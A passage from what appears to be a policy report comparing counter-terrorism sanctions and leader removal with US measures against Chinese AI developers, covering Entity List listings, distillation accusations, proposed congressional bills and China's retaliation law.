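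After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council passed Resolution 1373, which requires every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It names no groups, so governments can decide who counts as a terrorist. The political scientist Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), criticizes the resolution for its vague wording and for including no way to evaluate compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, filled part of this gap by publicly naming countries with weak controls. Indonesia was among them until 2015.

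### Where listings reduced attacks

Phillips tested whether American listings reduced violence, using data on 390 groups from 1970 to 2006. The State Department had listed 41 of them at some point. For each group and year, Phillips measured the change in the number of attacks from the year before, accounting for the group's age, earlier attacks, recent losses of leaders and conditions in the country where it mainly operated.

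On average, listed groups had about seven fewer attacks from one year to the next, relative to unlisted groups. The reduction was about 16 attacks in countries that had a military alliance with the United States, but listing made no significant difference elsewhere.

Phillips's explanation is that the United States can trace a payment or supply intelligence, but local police have to make the arrest. Indonesia resisted banning the group Jemaah Islamiyah until 2008, six years after the United States listed it, and Phillips's estimate of the effect of listing there is indistinguishable from zero. In the Philippines, a long-standing ally that cooperated much more closely, Phillips estimates that a listing reduced attacks by about 12 a year.

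Listing may not explain all of the drop in attacks in allied countries. American allies also receive weapons, training and intelligence, and in Colombia and the Philippines much of that help went to fighting listed groups. Phillips's main model doesn't control for military aid. The yearly changes also ranged from 253 fewer attacks to 311 more, so a few very active groups could account for much of the average. These problems make the benefit in allied countries uncertain, but they don't suggest that listing achieves much when the host government won't help.

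### Whether groups survive losing their leaders

Governments have also killed or arrested the leaders of many groups, and researchers disagree about how much lasting damage this does. A large 2009 study by the political scientist Jenna Jordan found that groups that had lost a leader were less likely to have collapsed than groups that had not. Price, who followed terrorist groups until they ended, reached the opposite conclusion, as did Patrick Johnston's study of guerrilla wars, *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012). Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), which covered many more cases than her first study, again found that removing leaders was ineffective overall.

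| Study | Cases | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Groups that kept their leaders | 53% of groups that lost a leader collapsed, against 70% of the others |
| Price, 2012 | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that kept their leaders | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston, 2012 | 118 attempts in 90 guerrilla wars, 1975–2003 | Failed attempts | Success raised the chance of the war ending that year by 27 percentage points, and of a government victory by 32 |
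| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 incidents, 1970–2016 | Groups that kept their leaders | No significant effect on survival |

Jordan's percentages from 2009 are weak evidence about whether losing a leader causes a group to end. A group that lasts thirty years gives the police far more chances to catch its leader than one that breaks up after two, so many groups that lost leaders may already have been unusually durable. Price's method addresses this by comparing groups of the same age. Even the simple percentages in Price's data show the opposite pattern from Jordan's. About 70 per cent of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with fewer than 60 per cent of the rest.

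But the groups Price studied often took a long time to end. Jordan (2012), reviewing both 2012 articles in *Article Review 15*, points out that only about 30 per cent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years. If a group breaks up ten years after its leader's arrest, something else may have destroyed it.

Governments may target a leader because they are already winning, which would make the removal look more useful than it was. Johnston addresses this problem best, by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, since the difference often comes down to luck, such as a late change in the leader's travel plans. Of the 118 attempts, 46 succeeded. The successes and failures were similar on most of the measures Johnston checked, such as the country's wealth and the size of its army. However, these results come from wars in which government forces were already fighting the group,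 and Johnston expects removing a leader to work better as part of a wider campaign than on its own.

Jordan and Price agree that a group's age matters. Jordan found in 2009 that groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse. Price estimates that the effect of losing a leader is about half as strong once a group is ten years old and may disappear after twenty years. Price found that size made no difference, while Jordan found that removing leaders rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members. Jordan's main example of resilience is Hamas, which has a large bureaucracy and provides social services. Its leadership survived 81 attempts to remove its members, according to a 2023 NDU Press review of the 2019 book.

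Removing a leader seems to be effective even without violence. In Price's results, arresting a leader shortened a group's life about as much as killing one, and resignations and expulsions shortened it too, according to Jordan's review. A leader in custody can also tell followers to stop. Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, the head of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), in 1999. From prison he called on the group to end its armed campaign, and it largely did so until 2004. In May 2025, after he asked it to disband, the group announced that it would.

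### Three governments that sheltered wanted men

Libya, Syria and the Taliban all came under heavy pressure to stop sheltering people another government wanted. Libya and Syria eventually gave in.

In 1991, American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans with bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, an attack that killed 270 people. From April 1992, the UN Security Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to the country. In 1993 it also froze some Libyan government funds and banned the supply of certain oil equipment, though Libya could still export oil. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council immediately suspended the sanctions.

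In 1998 the United States and Britain accepted a trial of the two Lockerbie suspects before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, which they had previously resisted. African governments had also announced that they would stop observing the flight ban on Libya, which would weaken the sanctions. Prosecutors described both suspects as Libyan intelligence officers, and Libya could have found them at any time. It needed a good enough reason to give them up, and a trial that its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, could accept without seeming to surrender to Washington.

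Syria gave in much faster. It had sheltered Öcalan for most of two decades while the PKK fought the Turkish state, partly to gain influence over Turkey in a dispute about Euphrates water. In the autumn of 1998, Turkey moved troops to the border and threatened war. Syria made Öcalan leave in October and agreed later that month to ban the PKK from its territory. Turkey's army was far stronger, and Syria valued Öcalan mainly as a bargaining chip, so protecting him wasn't worth a war.

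The Taliban had less to lose from sanctions. Only three governments recognised them, and Afghanistan had little foreign trade or air traffic. Bin Laden also gave them money and fighters. According to Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar agreed in June 1998 to hand over bin Laden, but changed his mind after American missiles hit Afghanistan that August. If Turki's account is true, the strikes made a deal harder to reach.

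After 11 September the United States threatened the Taliban with war. The Taliban asked for evidence and offered to send bin Laden to a third country for trial, but the United States rejected the offer. They had lost power by the end of the year, but bin Laden escaped. In 2020 the Taliban, who were close to regaining power, promised not to let al-Qaeda threaten the United States from Afghan soil, but the promise did not provide for inspectors. Two years later an American drone strike killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in Kabul.

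### Strong hosts and weak hosts

Political scientists use the term "triadic coercion" for coercing a government to make it act against a private group on its soil. Pearlman and Atzili's *Triadic Coercion* (2018) examines seventy years of Israeli attempts against all its neighbours. It argues that a weak host government can't meet the demand, although a state would prefer a weak opponent in an ordinary conflict. To control an armed group, a government needs leaders who can agree on a policy, police and soldiers who can carry it out, and enough authority to survive the anger it causes.

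The clearest comparison is between Egypt before and after 1956. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed from Egyptian-held territory to attack Israelis, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. King Farouk's government and the officers who overthrew it both wanted to prevent the raids, but neither had enough control over the Gaza Strip. President Nasser's political victory in the Suez War of 1956, followed by sweeping reforms, made his regime much stronger. Egypt then took effective measures along the border, and attacks on Israel from its territory stopped.

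Pearlman and Atzili note that Nasser also learned from the war how strong Israel was, which gave him a better reason to prevent raids. UN peacekeepers patrolled the border from 1957 to 1967. Egypt's experience is consistent with Pearlman and Atzili's theory, but because of these other changes, it is unclear how much of the calm came from a stronger regime.

Lebanon in 2006 is the opposite case. After Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, Israel bombed Lebanese infrastructure and demanded that the government take responsibility. The government was too weak to disarm Hezbollah's powerful private army. When a minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Israel's chief of staff reportedly replied that this was not his business. Hezbollah had killed about four Israelis a year in the six years before the war. The war killed 165 Israelis, equal to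 about forty years of deaths at that rate.

Israel may have deterred Hezbollah by attacking it directly. Hezbollah's leader said that August that he wouldn't have ordered the capture if he had expected such a war, and the border was fairly quiet for most of the next seventeen years. But Lebanon's government did not gain control of the group. In the indirect-control model, punishing a local authority makes sense only if it can reduce the disturbances by trying harder, and Lebanon's government hardly could.

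Pearlman and Atzili attribute Israel's continued use of the strategy to its strategic culture, a shared belief among its leaders and public that hitting back is right and restores deterrence. The two researchers found no serious official attempt to calculate whether the strategy would work. A government angry about a foreign AI project could make the same mistake, especially if voters want to see it punish someone.

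South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* applies the idea of triadic coercion to India's dealings with Bhutan and Pakistan and also finds that the host's strength matters. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) considers cases in which the middle party is itself a powerful state. In 1938, for example, Nazi Germany got Britain and France to pressure Czechoslovakia, and in 1973 the Soviet Union got the United States to restrain Israel. In those cases the middle party had influence over the final target, much as the United States has over allies that supply AI companies.

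### Applying the evidence to AI companies

Financial measures are likely to hurt an AI company more than a terrorist group. Phillips mentions that al-Qaeda sent its operatives $100,000 in cash for an attack in Turkey in 2003. Training a frontier model can cost a thousand times as much, and a company can't pay for a data centre in cash. It needs banks, chip suppliers and a power company, all of which keep records and have business of their own to protect. It also needs customers, who can usually find another product if buying from the company becomes risky.

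American measures against a Chinese developer could work despite Phillips's results. China's government won't help enforce them, but the developer may depend more on suppliers in countries that will. Huawei lost its best chipmaker even though Beijing opposed the American rule, because the chipmaker was in Taiwan and complied. Cooperation from the countries that supply an AI company can partly replace cooperation from its home government, until the company can get what it needs at home.

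Governments will find it harder to agree to act against AI companies than against terrorists. Dozens of countries keep terrorist lists, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, according to the ICCT, a research centre in The Hague. Few would make it a crime to do business with a popular AI company that had broken no local law. The UN Security Council can't be used against the most important companies either, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution against their own.

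Removing leaders should achieve less against companies than against terrorist groups. Price argues that terrorist groups depend heavily on their leaders because the groups are violent, secret and held together by shared values. A secret group avoids writing down how it works, and its leader may avoid training a successor who could become a rival. Abimael Guzmán, who led Peru's Shining Path, prepared no successor, and the group declined after police captured him in 1992. Drug cartels are violent and secret too, but the prospect of profit attracts new leaders quickly. According to a summary of Price's work by Harvard's Belfer Center, losing a leader is unlikely to cripple a group that has only one of the three features.

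An AI company has written procedures, deputies and a board that can appoint a new chief executive within a day. Jordan, who disputes much of Price's argument, gives bureaucracy as a main reason why some terrorist groups survive the loss of a leader. Both accounts therefore imply that most companies would carry on after losing a chief executive, as Yandex did after sanctions led its founder to resign.

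Some AI companies resemble values-based groups because their staff believe in a mission and in the person leading it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. So replacing a leader can be very disruptive. But the employees were threatening to continue their work elsewhere, so an outside government that wanted the work to stop would have gained little if they had left. A small start-up built around one researcher is probably more vulnerable to losing that person, at least until it has trained a model that others can keep developing.

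Weak government is less of an obstacle in the countries that matter most for AI. Lebanon couldn't disarm Hezbollah, but AI developers have no armed forces with which to resist the Chinese or US government. Both governments, however, may want their companies to succeed and so be reluctant to restrain them.

In that respect, Libya and Syria are the more relevant cases. Both governments could meet the demand, and both did so once the harm from sheltering the wanted men outweighed the benefit. But a leading AI company matters far more to its government than Öcalan did to Syria. Compliance was also easy to check in Libya and Syria, since the suspects appeared in court and Öcalan turned up in other countries. If a government said it had stopped a training run, outsiders might have no comparable evidence. And nobody could safely threaten China or the United States with war, as Turkey threatened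 Syria.

Pearlman and Atzili's warning applies better to smaller countries where smugglers pass on chips or developers rent data centres. Some of these governments may lack the customs officers or technical staff to detect this activity, and threatening them would be pointless until they had the means to comply. The campaign against terrorist financing suggests a more practical approach, in which every country has the same duty and outside reviewers check each country's compliance against published standards. The United States could offer training and equipment to governments that want to comply, and reserve penalties for those that could act but choose not to.

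Labelling a group can also make later negotiations harder. Phillips reports that the United States never completed the process of listing the Taliban as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, partly because officials in Washington and Kabul wanted to keep negotiations possible. The label is hard to remove. Of the 46 groups listed during the years Phillips studied, 33 were still on the list when the article appeared. If an outside government publicly calls an AI company a criminal enterprise, its officials may later find it hard to sign an agreement with the company, and the company's home government may find it humiliating to enforce one.

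## Measures against AI developers since 2019

Since 2019, the United States has acted directly against foreign AI developers, almost all of them Chinese. Most of the measures are Entity List entries. American officials have justified them by citing surveillance, military research, theft and smuggling. In these cases, officials never asked a developer to stop building a system on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

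| Date | Target | American officials' reason | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | Surveillance in Xinjiang | On the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Zhipu | Military research | On the Entity List |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Inspur subsidiaries | Military computing | On the Entity List |
| 2025 | DeepSeek | Support for China's military | Approved for the Entity List, but unpublished |
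| July 2026 | Moonshot | Alleged copying and use of banned chips | Threatened, but not sanctioned |
| October 2026 | MiraclePlus, Zhisuan and three investment entities | Theft of Google's trade secrets | Property frozen |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other firms | Risk of passing on AI chips | On the Entity List |

### Three companies listed over Xinjiang

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Most were police bodies, but eight were companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, which sold facial recognition, and iFlytek, which sold speech recognition. Commerce published no terms for getting off the list. The companies would presumably have had to stop supplying technology for surveillance in Xinjiang and convince American officials that they wouldn't start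 again.

SenseTime reportedly sold its share of a policing venture in Xinjiang that April, six months before the listing. Little public evidence suggests that any of the three gave up police work because of the listing.

The measures made it harder for two of the targeted companies, Megvii and SenseTime, to raise money. Megvii had applied to sell shares in Hong Kong in August 2019. It let the application lapse, tried Shanghai instead, and withdrew from there in 2024, though its losses would have worried investors anyway. SenseTime was about to sell its first shares in December 2021 when the US Treasury barred Americans from buying them. It postponed the sale, found more Chinese investors, some of them state-backed, to replace the lost foreign money, and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

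iFlytek sells mainly to Chinese schools, hospitals and government bodies, and its revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. In 2023 it launched a large language model and worked with Huawei on the hardware for training it. Albertson and colleagues found that a listing cut the average Chinese firm's revenue by more than half, so iFlytek did unusually well. It had few foreign customers to lose.

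SenseTime also told investors that its listing covered only a Beijing subsidiary and left the rest of the group free to buy American goods. In September 2025 Commerce tried to close this gap with a rule that extended a listing to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Six weeks later it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce with China, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* explains. The article also cites findings by Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, that some listed Chinese technology firms had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

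### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu, a Beijing start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, was the first developer of large language models to be put on the US Entity List mainly for its own AI research. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, saying that its research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

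Six months later it released GLM-4.5, a strong open-weight model, and in February 2026 the larger GLM-5. It had also been moving to Chinese chips. It adapted its language models to run on chips from several Chinese makers, and in January 2026 it published an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. That same month it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. The Entity List doesn't stop anyone from buying a company's shares, although separate American rules restrict some investment in Chinese AI.

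The listing didn't stop Zhipu. It is harder to say whether it slowed the company, because nobody knows what Zhipu would have built otherwise. The nearest comparison is with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Chinese start-ups that Commerce didn't list. They also released strong models in this period, and MiniMax sold its first shares in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. No obvious gap opened between Zhipu and the others, but the four companies had different staff, money and plans, so the comparison is weak evidence about the listing's effect.

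The effect may have been small partly because the country-wide chip controls of 2022 already applied to Zhipu and its competitors, so the listing added few restrictions. The listing matters more when the general controls loosen. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. Listed companies would normally still be refused, so Zhipu's competitors could apply for chips that Zhipu had little hope of getting. Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service that month because it was short of computing power, but so were most Chinese developers.

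In September 2026 American agencies named Zhipu, under its international brand Z.AI, among the companies they accused of copying American models. If the accusation is right, the listing had not made Zhipu more careful about American complaints. A company already on the list has less to lose from a second offence, unless the government has a heavier penalty ready or credibly offers to lift the first one.

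### A research institute and a server maker

The next listings came in March 2025, when Commerce added about 80 organisations from several countries. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, and six subsidiaries of Inspur, one of the world's largest makers of servers. CyberScoop reported that one stated aim was to keep the Chinese government from acquiring very powerful computers that it could use to build military AI.

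The academy said it was shocked, denied the accusation and asked for the decision to be withdrawn, and it continued to release models. Inspur's main subsidiary reported a revenue rise of about 90 per cent in the first half of 2025, as Chinese internet companies bought servers for AI. This doesn't show that the restrictions were harmless, because the subsidiary may have been using chips bought before the listing. It had ample warning, since Commerce had listed its parent company two years earlier.

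### The listing that Commerce held back

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that appeared to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Later that year the committee that decides on Entity List additions approved DeepSeek for the list. Reuters reported in June 2026, in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, that the US Commerce Department had not published the entry or those of more than 100 other companies. At least 75 of the companies approved for listing worked on chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

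According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The Commerce Department had listed no one since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Experts quoted in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the reported delay a positive signal for US-China relations.

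An unpublished listing imposes no duty on suppliers. They already needed licences to send DeepSeek the most advanced chips, but they could sell it many less advanced goods without one. DeepSeek is widely known to develop AI. One of Reuters' sources thought the delay mattered more for obscure companies, since American suppliers may not know what those companies do.

Once the decision leaked, it could also work as a threat, because DeepSeek now knew that its listing was ready. But DeepSeek knew that Washington was withholding the listing to protect relations with Beijing. As long as it expected the truce to last, it had little reason to think that changing its conduct would protect it. Withholding the listing left American officials something to bargain with, but there is no public sign that they offered the company terms.

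In February 2026 a senior US official said DeepSeek was believed to have trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. That October the US government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews. Such an order removes some potential customers but doesn't restrict what DeepSeek can buy.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Singapore-based Megaspeed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a significant risk that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users but did not assert that they had done so.

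These firms aren't AI developers, but listing them may affect developers more than listing one more Chinese laboratory would. Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad and carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia, and Just Security points out that putting only the developer on the Entity List can't restrict either practice. Acting against intermediaries outside China probably also causes less friction with Beijing.

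### Warnings about distillation

Since early 2026 the main American complaint has been distillation. Developers commonly distill their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission, under false identities.

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts. On 23 April the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. In the same memorandum, it promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies,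 and it sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. The United States did not publicly threaten the companies until months later.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI model makers with sanctions in a television interview on 21 July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The government would first examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Bessent set no deadline and didn't say how a company could avoid the sanctions. A White House official then accused Moonshot of using American models and banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

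The threat was too vague to give Moonshot much reason to respond, and carrying it out would also hurt Americans. Nearly 200 US start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models, according to Chen and Li (2026) (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). By early December the United States had announced no sanctions on Moonshot.

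On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It recommended defences to American companies but imposed no penalty. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that American companies also used distillation. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li complain that the agencies published no evidence. Anthropic published evidence two days after the advisory, and its report led the Chinese regulator to open its own inquiry on data security grounds.

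The copying seems to have grown during these months. Anthropic's September count of exchanges was about twelve times its February figure, though it covered seven companies instead of three. For Moonshot alone, the count rose from 3.4 million to about 23 million. The two reports cover different periods and methods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the practice, so the real increase could be much smaller. Some of the activity also came before Bessent's threat. Still, the figures show no sign that the warnings reduced the copying.

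### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would turn such complaints into a formal procedure. The House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is based on a proposal by Representative Bill Huizenga that Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described in April. The Senate bill, S. 5252, is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), which has four sponsors from both parties. Each bill would give the government 180 days to determine who had copied American models without authorisation and would require a public list of the offenders.

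The House and Senate bills differ on whether the penalties are mandatory. Under the House bill, officials would vote on whether to add each offender to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze its assets. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to add every offender to the list and the president to freeze its property. The president could waive either penalty for a particular company after certifying to Congress that this was in the national interest and explaining why.

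Just Security prefers the discretion in the House bill because a president who can postpone a freeze can offer to withhold it if a company stops copying, whereas automatic sanctions leave nothing to negotiate. This is a good argument if the president does negotiate. But DeepSeek's unpublished listing shows that discretion also allows months of inaction without explanation. The Senate bill's waiver is a sensible compromise because it would let the president spare a company but require a written reason. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify what conduct would end the sanctions. A company would appear on the public list only for copying in the past year, but its Entity List entry and asset freeze could continue long after it had stopped.

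Under the Senate bill, breaking a model owner's terms of service could also count as an attack if those terms forbid using the model's outputs to train another model. Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and timing. The bill's definition of an offender includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so it might also cover a company in France or South Korea. The bill exempts training that the model's owner permits.

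The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 22 April 2026, and according to Just Security, Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The U.S. Senate referred the other bill to its banking committee on 5 August. Neither had become law by early December. If both did, a company could lose its access to banks for copying Claude to make a harmless translation tool, but would not break either law by building a dangerous model from its own research.

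### Linwei Ding and MiraclePlus

The October 2026 sanctions stemmed from a more traditional theft. Linwei Ding worked at Google on software for computers that train AI models while secretly working with two companies in China. In 2023 Ding founded one of them, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to train large models. According to Business Today (2026), prosecutors said the company's documents described plans to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for Chinese needs.

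In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August the judge found too little evidence of that and overturned the seven espionage counts. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that any of his colleagues in China were connected with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

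The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts.

Seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, two funds and a related partnership of MiraclePlus, and MiraclePlus itself, a Beijing programme that finances and trains start-ups. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the grounds were that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

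The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The United States had first used it that February, against a Russian company that trades in software exploits and against the company's owner, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Just Security had advised against using the act to punish distillation because it's unclear whether a model's outputs are trade secrets, a doubt that did not apply to Google's internal documents.

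The terms of the sanctions are severe. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) blocks all property of the listed investment entities under US jurisdiction and prohibits almost all transactions with them, except imports of goods. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. Americans who already do business with them have until 19 January 2027 to wind some of it down, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

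According to the Chinese outlet TMTPost, MiraclePlus said the next day that OFAC had listed it without any prior communication, that it had never invested in Zhisuan, and that it was trying to get the sanctions lifted. Its denial conflicts with the State Department's account. Both could be true if, for example, MiraclePlus had agreed to invest but never paid, though neither side has said so.

Whether MiraclePlus or the State Department is right, the sanctions serve mainly as punishment and as a warning to other investors. The harm the department alleges was done in 2023, and if MiraclePlus is right, it has no misconduct to stop and can get off the list only by proving that officials made a mistake. The warning could have some effect because venture funds often have foreign partners and dollar accounts, which may leave them more exposed than the start-ups they finance. A fund that fears sanctions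 might ask a founder more questions about where the technology came from, but the sanctions give it no similar reason to ask whether the technology is safe.

China's commerce ministry immediately called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

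### China's law against foreign sanctions

China's legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law on 10 June 2021, and it took effect the same day. The law lets Chinese authorities retaliate when a foreign country uses what they regard as a pretext to suppress China, or imposes discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations.

China's countermeasures list can include anyone who directly or indirectly helped to draft, decide or carry out the foreign measure, that person's spouse and close relatives, and the senior managers of a listed organisation. Listed people can face deportation as well as the asset freezes, visa refusals and bans on dealings. The decision is final, so they can't challenge it in a Chinese court, although officials can lift it if circumstances change.

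China first used the law that July, against Wilbur Ross and six other American people and organisations, after Washington warned companies about the risks of doing business in Hong Kong. Ross had been commerce secretary during the ZTE and Huawei cases but had already left office. In December 2023, China sanctioned the company Kharon over its research on Xinjiang. Companies that supply evidence for American measures can therefore become targets too, a risk that American AI developers might consider before publishing accusations against Chinese competitors.

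The effect of Chinese sanctions depends on how much the target needs from China. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so they would lose few customers to a trade ban. Just Security expects Beijing to restrict rare earth exports instead, as it did in 2025. That would hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

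The law also forbids any organisation or person to carry out, or help carry out, a discriminatory foreign measure against Chinese citizens or organisations, and the victims can sue for damages. An international bank with a branch in Shanghai could face penalties from OFAC if it kept MiraclePlus as a customer and a lawsuit in China if it dropped MiraclePlus because of OFAC. Banks usually fear the American penalty more, so in practice such a bank may close the account and give another reason.

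### What a demand about safety would change

An outside government that feared a dangerous AI project would probably use the same tools. Zhipu and iFlytek have kept building models while on the Entity List, which shows that a Chinese developer can do so at least when it has domestic customers and can get chips from Huawei. A listing imposed for safety reasons would cut off the same goods, so there is no reason to expect it to slow a developer more.

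The record is much weaker evidence about whether a developer would agree to a demand. ZTE knew what it had to do to get its suppliers back, but nobody publicly offered Zhipu or Moonshot comparable terms. Their failure to change course doesn't show that they would have refused a specific request, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, if accepting had meant access to better chips.

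A safety demand might be easier for Beijing to accept, because it doesn't want dangerous systems on its own territory either. But American officials have talked openly about winning as well as about security. On the day the September advisory came out, an American outlet quoted Bessent saying there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI contest. Chinese officials who hear that will find it hard to believe that the next American demand is only about safety. They might be more easily convinced if American companies had to meet the same requirement.

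The campaign against distillation could make AI somewhat safer as a side effect. Just Security cites research suggesting that a model trained on another model's outputs can gain the other model's abilities without all of its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities for cyberattacks or worse. Preventing distillation would reduce that risk but would not stop a developer from building an equally capable model independently and leaving out the safeguards.

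### The case for sanctions and the worry about safety talks

Just Security bases its case for sanctions on developers' incentives. Copying saves a developer a great deal of money, and American companies can only close the accounts they detect, which the copiers replace within hours. As long as developers face almost no penalty when caught, more copying is the rational choice. The article proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. If they continued, the president would create a new sanctions programme that could stop American cloud companies from selling them computing power and could freeze the assets of individual executives, researchers and engineers. Freezing all of the companies' assets would come last. At each step, Washington would state what the companies had to do for it to ease the pressure.

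This plan is better designed than what Washington has done, because the companies would know how to avoid the next penalty. The first step would probably have less effect than expected, given how little Zhipu's listing seems to have changed. The later steps would hurt more, but Beijing has promised to retaliate.

Critics of sanctions worry that they cut off the people who would have to cooperate on safety. Chinese experts quoted by Chen and Li in a state newspaper warn that mistrust between countries could spread from trade to safety testing and research. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that argument, but two of the American listings give it some support. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had co-hosted a meeting that March at which leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on dangers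 that AI developers should never risk. The United States added both organizations to the Entity List within a year of the Seoul summit.

Listing a company doesn't forbid Americans to talk to it, and published research is outside export controls. But unpublished methods for testing a model may count as controlled technology, and a cautious university lawyer could advise against meeting the company. Just Security therefore proposes an exception for talks on AI safety and risk, modelled on an existing one for work on technical standards. The exception would have almost no downside. It would be needed even more if the United States began freezing the assets of individual researchers, since an American host might then need permission to pay for a sanctioned scientist's hotel room.

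So far the damage to official talks has been limited. Washington and Beijing agreed on their AI dialogue two weeks after the September advisory, and their presidents met in Shenzhen a month after the sanctions on MiraclePlus. But by then Washington had spared DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two developers whose punishment Beijing would have minded most. Nobody yet knows whether the dialogue would continue if Washington sanctioned either of them.

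## How much AI companies stand to lose abroad

The Entity List seems to have done Zhipu and iFlytek little harm, partly because both sell mostly in China. Most other developers have more to lose abroad, though the government that wants to restrain them often doesn't control what they would lose. Timing also matters, because a developer with enough chips in stock for two years can finish a model due in six months, whatever happens to its supplier.

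### Chips, memory and chipmaking machines

A developer that loses its chip supplier can keep using the chips it already has, usually for several years. A cut-off therefore delays later models more than the one already in training.

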